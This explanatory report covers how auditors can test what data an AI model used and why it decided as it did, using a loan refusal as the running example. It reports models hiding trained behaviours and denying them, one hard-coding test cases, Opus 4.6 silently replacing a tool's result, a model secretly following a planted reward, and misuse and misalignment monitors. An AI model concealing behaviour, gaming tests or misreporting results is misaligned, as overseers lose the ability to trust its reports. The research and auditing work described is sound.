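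If the model never trained on the published string, that string is no more likely to come first than any of the other 999, so its chance of doing so is 1 in 1,000. If the owner counts any of the top k places out of N as a success, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. At most k strings can be in the model's top k places, so if its training did not depend on which string was chosen, a randomly chosen string is among them with probability at most k/N. This holds however the model works, even if it treats some strings oddly, and nobody has to train another model.

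The bound holds only if the choice was random and had no effect on the rest of the training data. A meaningless hidden string meets the second condition because nobody will discuss it. The owner should also deposit a hash of the full list and the chosen string with someone else beforehand. Otherwise, the owner could rank the strings first and then claim to have published the top one. Repeating the test also makes an accidental success more likely. If each of 100 independent tests has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding by accident, the chance that at least one does is about 10%.

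A success shows that the string was in the training data, but the developer may have got it from a copy of the page on another site. A failure shows very little, since the developer may have stripped out hidden text, or a string that appeared only once in the data may have left no trace in the model. The test also requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers, and it can't be used on a post that the applicant published years ago without a string.

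Watermarking works on a similar principle. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the owner uses a language model to produce text that slightly favours words from one list. A model later trained on this text picks up some of that preference, which a statistical test can detect.

### Verbatim extraction

Sometimes a model reproduces the text itself. If the applicant types the first few words of her post and the model continues with the next 50 exactly, chance is not a plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts she tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. With 100 prompts and a billion plausible continuations, the rate is about 1 in 10 million. This assumes that all continuations are about equally likely beforehand, so the passage has to be long and distinctive. For example, continuing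 "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not evidence that a model was trained on a particular document.

The prompt must not contain the passage, and the tester has to turn off web search, since a model that looks up the passage can copy it without having trained on it. Extraction then proves that the passage was in the training data in some form, possibly as a quotation on another site. A summary is much weaker evidence. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model could learn enough to do that from encyclopedia articles about the books. A failed extraction doesn't prove that the provider left the passage out of the training data, because models can't recite most of what they train on.

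### Did the training data change the output?

Suppose the applicant does prove that her post was in the data. The loan model has recommended a refusal and written that "people who consolidate their debts often fall behind again", which is close to something she once posted. She might now claim three different things:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The post was in the training data | A search of the dataset, a planted string or verbatim extraction |
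| The post resembles the output | A text search |
| The post changed the output | Training again without the post, or an estimate of what that would do |

OLMoTrace, an output-tracing tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long stretches of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the training data, usually within seconds. It can do this only because the institute has the complete dataset to search. A match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, and the tool's developers warn against reading it that way. The same phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and a document from which the model learned a fact won't match if its wording is different.

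*Training-data attribution* addresses the third claim by estimating how an output depends on individual training examples. Its best-known tool, the influence function, comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning in 2017. It estimates how much an output f would change if the developer removed one example z from the training data:

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

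Here n is the number of training examples, θ is the model's weights, and L(z, θ) is the model's error on example z. The gradient, ∇, gives the effect of a small change in each weight. H is a table of second derivatives of the average error over all the training data, and shows how strongly that data holds the weights in place. Read from right to left, the formula gives z's pull on the weights, how far the weights would move without it, and how much that move would change the output.

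Suppose a lender's model has a single weight, the predicted risk of default, which is the same for everyone. Trained on ten past loans, three of which defaulted, the model predicts a risk of 0.30. If L is half the squared error, then H is 1 and the gradient for a defaulted loan is 0.30 − 1 = −0.70. The formula estimates that removing this loan would change the predicted risk by −0.70 / 10 = −0.07, to 0.23. Retraining without the loan gives two defaults in nine loans, or about 0.22.

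For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion times a billion entries, too many to write out. Koh and Liang instead used an iterative method to estimate the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic simplified H into separate blocks, which let them study language models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023. Another method, TracIn, doesn't use H. It measures how closely the gradients for the example and the output align in saved copies of the model from different points in training, then adds up the results.

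These shortcuts are not the only source of uncertainty. The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the error, which large networks often don't reach. Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that influence estimates for neural networks are often a poor match for the results of actual retraining. Even a correct estimate can mislead when the training data contains duplicates. If a hundred people posted the same remark about debt, removing one post would change almost nothing, but removing all of them might change the answer. The calculation also requires the model's weights and training data, so the applicant would depend on the provider or a regulator to carry it out.

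### Orders to delete models

Regulators need evidence of what data a model was trained on when they order a company to delete it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on Facebook users, to delete algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part" from that data, as the law firm Mintz (2024) reports. In January 2021, the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company. It had alleged that Everalbum misled users about its face recognition feature and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied this, but it had 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with the improperly obtained data.

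In December 2023, the FTC's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further and required the company to tell third parties to delete such products too. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", and *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reported that the remedy might fall out of use.

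Everalbum, by then called Paravision, confirmed the deletion in its own compliance report in January 2022. To check such a report, an investigator would first need to know which models the order covers. The order's words "in part" plausibly cover a model that the company fine-tuned from an affected model or trained on an affected model's outputs, and only training records can reveal those connections. The investigator would then need to find every copy, including backups and copies that customers hold. A log can show that someone ran a delete command on one server, but it can't rule out other copies.

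The company will probably also have a replacement model. Showing that its hash differs from the old model's proves little, because changing a single weight would change the hash. Stronger evidence would be a complete record of the replacement's training, including dataset hashes that the company deposited with the regulator before training began, and a repeat of part of the training to check whether the results match.

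The investigator could also run a membership test on the replacement model. Comparing thousands of users' photos with similar photos that the company never had would give much better evidence than testing any single photo. But finding nothing in one person's photos would be very weak evidence that the company hadn't used them. In the OLMo experiment, the main test missed more than 96% of the documents that the researchers had themselves added to the training data.

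## What does mechanistic interpretability add?

Suppose that changing the neighbourhood in the loan applicant's file cuts refusals from 28 of 30 runs to 9. The rerun test shows that the neighbourhood mattered, but not how the model used it. The model may have treated it as a sign of low wealth, of the applicant's ethnic group or of falling house prices, and a lender would find some of these explanations much harder to defend than others. Logs, attestations and data-flow maps can't distinguish between them either, because the input and output are the same in each case.

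Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the internal representation that carried the address's influence, and what the model computed from it, which requires white-box access. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it holds a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and each layer reads the list and adds to its values. Researchers most often study these activations, but a single one usually means little, so they need a way to turn the list into something a person can understand.

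### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one that detects whether an applicant lives in a poor area, a researcher runs the model on thousands of applications, half of them from poor areas, saves the activations from one layer, and fits weights that separate the two groups.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a probability p from an activation x:

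p = σ(w · x + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation, b is a constant, and σ converts any total into a value between 0 and 1. If the activation is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (1, 0.5, −2) and b is −1.5, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 1.5 = −1, and the probability is 27%.

A probe may need very little data. Anthropic researchers tested this on models they had trained to misbehave in certain circumstances. They subtracted a model's activations for the answer "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" from its activations for the answer "yes". This difference alone worked well as a probe for when the model was about to misbehave. Researchers don't yet know whether it would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone training it to.

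### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A probe can find only the concept it was trained to find. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a large dictionary of features, each with its own fixed direction, by training to reconstruct every activation accurately as a sum of only a few features. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

For example, the dictionary might contain the direction (1, 0, 1), which is active in texts about debt, and (0, 2, 1), which is active in texts about low pay. The activation (3, 2, 4) is then three times the debt direction plus the low-pay direction. A larger dictionary might also contain the direction (3, 2, 4), which is active in texts about people who can't keep up with their repayments, and would describe the same activation with that one feature. Both descriptions are exact, so the features an auditor sees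 depend partly on the size of the dictionary and how strongly training favoured short descriptions. A dictionary can also lack a feature for a concept that the model represents, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the model.

An *attribution graph* traces how features affect one another and the output in a single answer. It estimates the strength of each link using gradients, which measure how much a result would change if a feature changed very slightly.

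*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses such a graph to study an odd answer from Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to do a calculation with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

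An audit log would show that the tool returned 492 and the model answered 491, but not where 491 came from. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model was reading the question, before it called the tool. They influenced the final answer more than the "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. The model had apparently worked out the answer in advance and used its own result instead of the tool's.

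### Natural language autoencoders

The researchers had first suspected this explanation because of a newer tool. A *natural language autoencoder* describes activations in sentences. It consists of two language models, which begin as copies of the model under study:

1. The first receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it.
2. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
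3. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

Before this training starts, both models are trained on summaries of the text that produced each activation. The score is the share of the variation in the activations that the second model reproduces. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The pair scores about 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6–0.8 after full training.

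The descriptions can lead researchers to causes they would not have thought to test. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions had mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. With "vodka" replaced by "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

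But the training does not reward a description for being true. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. False claims like this were common and did not become rarer with more training. Claims were more often right when they were about the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

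Those checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text. A description may also include claims about things that aren't in the text, for example that the model predicts people from the applicant's neighbourhood will default. These claims need a different kind of test because nobody can look them up.

### Changing an activation

The applicant's file contains her address, so the activations will probably contain some trace of it whether or not it affects the recommendation. A probe that recovers the neighbourhood, or a feature that is active for it, shows that the information is present. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

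*Activation patching* does this by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Take the model's score for "refuse" minus its score for "approve" as the refusal score:

| Run | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| Original file, with an address in a poor area | 4.0 |
| Altered file, with an address in a wealthy area | −1.0 |
| Altered file, with one activation copied from the original run | 2.5 |

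Changing the address lowers the score by 5.0. Copying one activation back raises it by 3.5, although the model is still reading the wealthy address. The patched part therefore restores

(2.5 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) = 3.5 / 5.0 = 70%

of the difference. By repeating this for each layer and each token, the researcher can find where the address's influence passes through the model.

These percentages can add up to more than 100%, because two parts of the model that carry the same information might each restore 70%. The reverse test, copying the altered activation into the original run, can reveal this overlap. If the score falls only from 4.0 to 3.5, the model loses just 10% of the difference, so other parts must be able to supply the same information.

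Patching can also help establish what the activation represents. The researcher could take the activation from a run with an address in an equally poor area with a different ethnic make-up. If the patched activation still restores about 70%, it more likely carries information about wealth than about ethnicity. Rerunning the model with that address would show whether the recommendation changes, but patching shows where in the model the two addresses become interchangeable.

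Researchers can also write a new activation instead of copying one. In another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the code it always gave an odd one, so the code clearly mattered. The researchers then:

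1. took the description of the activation at the end of the code, which mentioned that even numbers earned a reward;
2. changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description;
3. had the second model rebuild an activation from each version;
4. added the difference between the two to the real activation.

The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the code in its instructions had not changed. A random change of the same kind had less effect. This is good evidence that the model had represented even numbers as rewarded, and that this representation affected its answer.

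Such edits are still crude. The researchers' attempts to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines. A strong edit can also push an activation to values that never occur in normal use, so the model's response may reveal little about how it usually works.

### More than one explanation

More than one explanation may pass an intervention test. For example, two groups of neurons in the loan model might both detect the combination of low income and high debt, and either group might be enough to cause a refusal. A researcher who switched off everything except the first group would still get the refusals, and would conclude that this group is the mechanism. Another researcher could do the same with the second group. Switching off either group alone would change nothing, which would make each look irrelevant.

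*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field's problems to a well-known neuroscience experiment. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested so many places that some matched by chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that feature attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can likewise give plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

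An auditor can ask for a simple version of such a test. If the lender's expert claims to have found how the model represents poor areas, the expert should run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model. If the result looks just as good, it may reflect patterns in the addresses rather than anything the model learned.

The explanation may also describe a substitute for the model. A sparse autoencoder doesn't rebuild activations perfectly, so a model running on the rebuilt versions behaves differently. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a language model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a path through several layers requires several autoencoders, which could make the predictions worse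 still. The estimate is an extrapolation and the tools have changed since, but a path found in the substitute may still not be the one the real model used.

### The case for individual neurons

One way to avoid the substitute is to study the network's own neurons, the units in each layer that each output a single number. Researchers largely gave up on this because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by their loosest measure.

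In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined the language model Qwen3-32B and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, roughly 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of a single concept. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

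Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who counts these weak responses will find more neurons with several jobs.

Other results from 2026 support at least part of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neuron-based descriptions can be as sparse as those from autoencoders, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly between neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, which another model could use to predict with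 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is easier to tell apart than text on a similar subject. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons do mix concepts.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of an Anthropic fellowship, studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two otherwise unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the answer "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts are still spread over many neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them.

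*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, reports that individual neurons explain the image model AlexNet less completely and less clearly than combinations of neurons do. This may be weak evidence about current language models, because AlexNet is old and Cammarata blames the messy neurons of another early image model on design flaws that later models don't share.

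Scale is a more practical worry. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

In the Qwen model, the strongest 7.8% is 320 neurons per layer for every token. For a loan application of 2,000 tokens, that is 640,000 activations in each layer. If the neurons were easy to interpret, an auditor would not have to rely on a substitute model, but would still need attribution or patching to find the few that mattered for the loan refusal.

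### What companies use now

In deployed systems, companies mainly use probes, and they use them to detect misuse rather than to explain decisions. The main reason is that probes need little extra computation. The model has already computed its activations, so the only added work is the probe's own calculation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) puts this at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a linear probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model. Running the model takes roughly 54 billion, about 140,000 times as many. In 2025, Anthropic found that linear probes could perform as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being monitored.

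Google uses probes in versions of Gemini that are open to the public. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested several designs on requests for help with cyberattacks. One important difficulty was length:

| Detector | Attacks missed in very long inputs | False alarms on harmless long inputs | Attacks missed when disguised by another AI model |
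|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| The probe the researchers selected | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The simple probe fails on long inputs because one harmful request hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads the text, but missed twice as many disguised attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

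The probe and the language model work well together. If the probe's score is very low or very high, the system uses that score. Otherwise, it sends the case to the language model. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. OpenAI monitors its own AI agents in a similar way. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer, ahead of a reviewing model, an investigating agent and human responders.

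Specialised probes can now beat language models at some of this work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Reflection AI's model Beam and trained on over a million labelled passages. When both were set to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. A language model labelled both the training and the test passages, which probably favours the probe because it was trained on that model's labels. On standalone requests, the language models did better when false alarms had to be rare.

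The probe raised a false alarm in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Running it on the same four GPUs as Beam reduced output by 4.8% with 64 users and increased the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth GPU cut the loss of output to 0.6% but increased the hardware by a quarter.

An alert from such a probe is evidence that the activations resembled those from passages someone had labelled harmful. That justifies a closer look at a conversation, but it would be a poor reason to give a loan applicant for a refusal, because the probe's score comes without an explanation.

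### Models trained to expose their concepts

All these methods are attempts to explain a model that nobody designed to be explained. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs instead built the explanation into their 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, which they describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Before training it, they assembled a library of over 33,000 concepts and used an automatic annotator to label more than a trillion tokens of text with them.

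Just before the output, Steerling-8B passes its activations through a layer that represents them as a sum of these named concepts and an unnamed part for whatever the library doesn't cover. The score of each possible next word is therefore also a sum, with one contribution from each concept. If such a model gave the word "refuse" a score of 4.0, the split might be:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
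| High debt | 2.1 |
| Low income | 0.9 |
| Poor area | 0.4 |
| Unnamed part | 0.6 |

This split is exact, so removing "poor area" from the sum lowers that word's score to 3.6. A Shapley value needs a reference input and a rule for dividing up combined effects, but the last step of this model is plain addition, so there are no combined effects to divide. The same design makes it easy to strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

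Steerling-8B also has a better way to remove words from its input. It was trained to generate text by filling in hidden words, so it has a learned representation for a position with no information. Someone can hide the applicant's address and measure the effect without giving the model a kind of input that was absent from its training, which is a common problem when LIME or SHAP removes a word. The system can also retrieve similar training data for any output, although similarity alone doesn't prove that those examples caused the output.

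Adding the concept layer appears to reduce capability only modestly. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2–16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of computation, the layer caused a small loss that did not grow with scale. As scale increased, the models also predicted the concepts better and relied less on the unnamed part. None of these experiments directly shows that the pattern holds for the largest commercial models, which are far bigger.

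The guarantee covers only the final addition. The concept names depend on the annotator, so a concept labelled "poor area" may also respond to something else, such as rented housing. The layers before the concept layer are an ordinary neural network, which can combine the inputs in any way. If the applicant's address makes the model represent her as short of money, the address's effect on the output could be counted under "low income", and the split would show zero for "poor area". Running the model again with the address hidden would reveal that effect.

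## Do tools that read a model's internals beat tests from outside?

Reading a model's activations requires its weights, which a lender has commercial reasons to keep secret. If an auditor could learn as much by questioning the loan model and rerunning it, the lender would have a good reason not to share the weights. To compare the two kinds of access, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer, so they often train an unusual behaviour into an ordinary model and see how often an auditor finds it. In three large studies from 2026, tools that read a model's internals seldom beat the best tests from outside, although the two were not always compared on equal terms.

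### Finding hidden behaviours

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours, so they rarely do.

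An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The best was an automated form of text completion, in which the model continues plain text instead of answering as an assistant. A second AI model wrote many different openings and gave the agent all the results.

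Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and the other half from sample conversations that showed it. To stop the models from confessing, the researchers trained some only on replies that kept the secret. They trained others on confessions as well, as examples of what to avoid.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools | Automated text completion |
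|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Secretive replies only | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Secretive replies and confessions | Success fell by 3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | Secretive replies only | About 34% with or without them | Modest gain |
| Conversations | Secretive replies and confessions | Success fell by 3.8 points | Gain of 2.1 points at most |

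The average of 46.9% covers five white-box tools, one of which lowered success by 11 points on this group of models. That tool changed activations to make the model more honest, but the model then often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed false leads. The other four tools must therefore have averaged about 51%, 11 points above chat alone.

White-box tools helped a lot in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Two of the automated black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 each.

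The black-box tools had some advantages that they might not have in an audit of a loan model. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well repeat them when it continues text, but a lender's model is unlikely to have been trained on descriptions of its own biases. Automation also mattered. When the agent had to write its own openings for text completion, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of runs it never tried the tool. The agent could also give the automated black-box tools hints about what to look for, while the tools that read activations used a fixed set of 50 general prompts.

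The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues were therefore measuring how much each tool helped this particular agent, and a more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

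### When the model's explanations are false

An auditor could also ask the model for its reasons. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much internal access adds when those reasons are true, false or missing. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third learned to state their true rule, a third learned to give a false one based on unrelated facts, and a third learned no explanation.

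An AI system saw ten decisions by a model, on randomly chosen inputs, together with the evidence from one tool. It proposed a rule and used it to predict the model's other 90 decisions. Its average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
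| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradient attribution estimates how much the decision would shift if the model's representation of a fact changed slightly, and relevance patching is a related method. The model's stated reasons matched or beat every internal tool when they were true. When they were false or missing, these two methods helped most and the other internal tools added almost nothing.

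Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores was explained by whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule. The figure was about 56% for relevance patching, 19% for gradient attribution and only about 2% for the logit lens, which shows the words that a model's intermediate layers already make likely. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored. It detected information that was present in the model, whether or not the model used it for the decision.

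The gains from internal access were still small. A simple program without access to the models' internals scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three conditions, about the same as gradient attribution. It had an advantage because it correctly assumed that every rule was a decision tree (a branching series of tests). When the rule used four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing. Relevance patching was much better at identifying the facts in these rules, but the system still couldn't work out the exact thresholds.

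The experiment also left out the most useful black-box test, changing one fact and rerunning the model, because the system couldn't choose its inputs. Anyone with the access needed to compute gradients can also run the model, and for a loan application with ten facts, changing each in turn would take little effort. Gradients are more useful for an application file of thousands of words, because one calculation covers the whole file. Consistent with this, relevance patching led by about 10 points when the system was given only three decisions, and its lead shrank as the number grew.

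### Predicting the effect of an edit

The behaviours in these two studies were artificial. *Would this change your answer?* instead looked for odd behaviour that nobody had trained in deliberately. The paper describes CHIVE, a system that explains such behaviour by editing the prompt and rerunning the model:

1. CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
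2. An AI investigator reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in some 10 to 15 ways, reruns the model 30 times on each version, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. An AI judge scores how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

A user asked Google's model Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said it returned 2 to 9, and misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 runs. The original names had apparently led the model to treat 10 as a maximum.

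The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded claims in between. Renaming the parameters reduced the error by 83 points, so that claim counts as true. Changing the loan applicant's neighbourhood cut refusals by 63 points, so a claim about that edit would also count as true.

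Another AI model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always saw the conversation transcript, and in some tests it could also use one of three tools that read activations. It wasn't allowed to edit the prompt or change the activations. Editing the prompt would have meant running the experiment whose result it had to predict, and changing the activations would have been close to that.

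The scores below are based on 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
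| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor do better than it did with the transcript alone, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings.

The tools' outputs usually described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The researchers checked the natural language autoencoder's output for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only three (0.6%). Weaker hints of a connection appeared for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones, and they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the transcript.

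Some hints were misleading. Gemma once had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. It filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, of whom xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. An auditor could make the same mistake with a loan file if a tool's output referred to the applicant's debts but the model had based its decision on her address.

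### Training models to predict themselves

The CHIVE researchers also used their experiments to train two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially on new cases, including cases drawn from a different source of prompts, and came within 0.03 of the score Opus 4.8 got from the transcript alone.

The training also helped with planted cues, which it had not covered. In one test, users gave their own opinion before asking for a moral judgement, and the model was asked whether its answer would change without that opinion. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model always answered yes. Afterwards, it detected 82% of the cases in which the opinion had changed its answer, with false alarms in 9% of the others. The 397-billion-parameter model still detected only 11% after training, so an auditor couldn't rely on its answer of no.

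When the researchers trained a different model on the same data about the first, it predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so this improvement doesn't seem to come from a model's special access to information about itself. An auditor could train a separate model to make these predictions, but would still need to rerun the first model to check them.

### Are the test models realistic?

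White-box tools looked better in several earlier studies of behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. One reason may be that a trained-in behaviour can activate a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. When a behaviour wasn't deliberately trained in, its cause is often in the prompt, such as a loan applicant's address, so it doesn't stand out in the activations.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that tools which read or change a model's activations can detect a trained habit easily or hardly at all, depending on the training method. The researchers gave small models one of three habits, such as preferring Italian food, using seven methods that produced each habit about equally often. The habit was often harder to detect when they built it into an ordinary stage of training instead of adding it afterwards, or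 when a model learned it from another model's outputs. A white-box tool that succeeds on a typical test model may therefore fail on one that acquired a bias during normal training.

Unrealistic test models can also make tools look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that the training used by Zhong and colleagues had damaged the models' general abilities. When they retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the damage caused some of the tools' failures.

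Wang and colleagues also trained medical models to have biases about a patient's race, sex or age. An AI auditor with white-box tools found the racial bias more reliably than one without them. But steering the model towards honesty made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. Black-box auditing worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. Similarly, stated reasons in the earlier study were most useful when they were true.

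### Thinking of the right cause

A rerun test can only confirm a cause that someone has thought to test. Internal tools might suggest a cause to test, even if they can't prove it.

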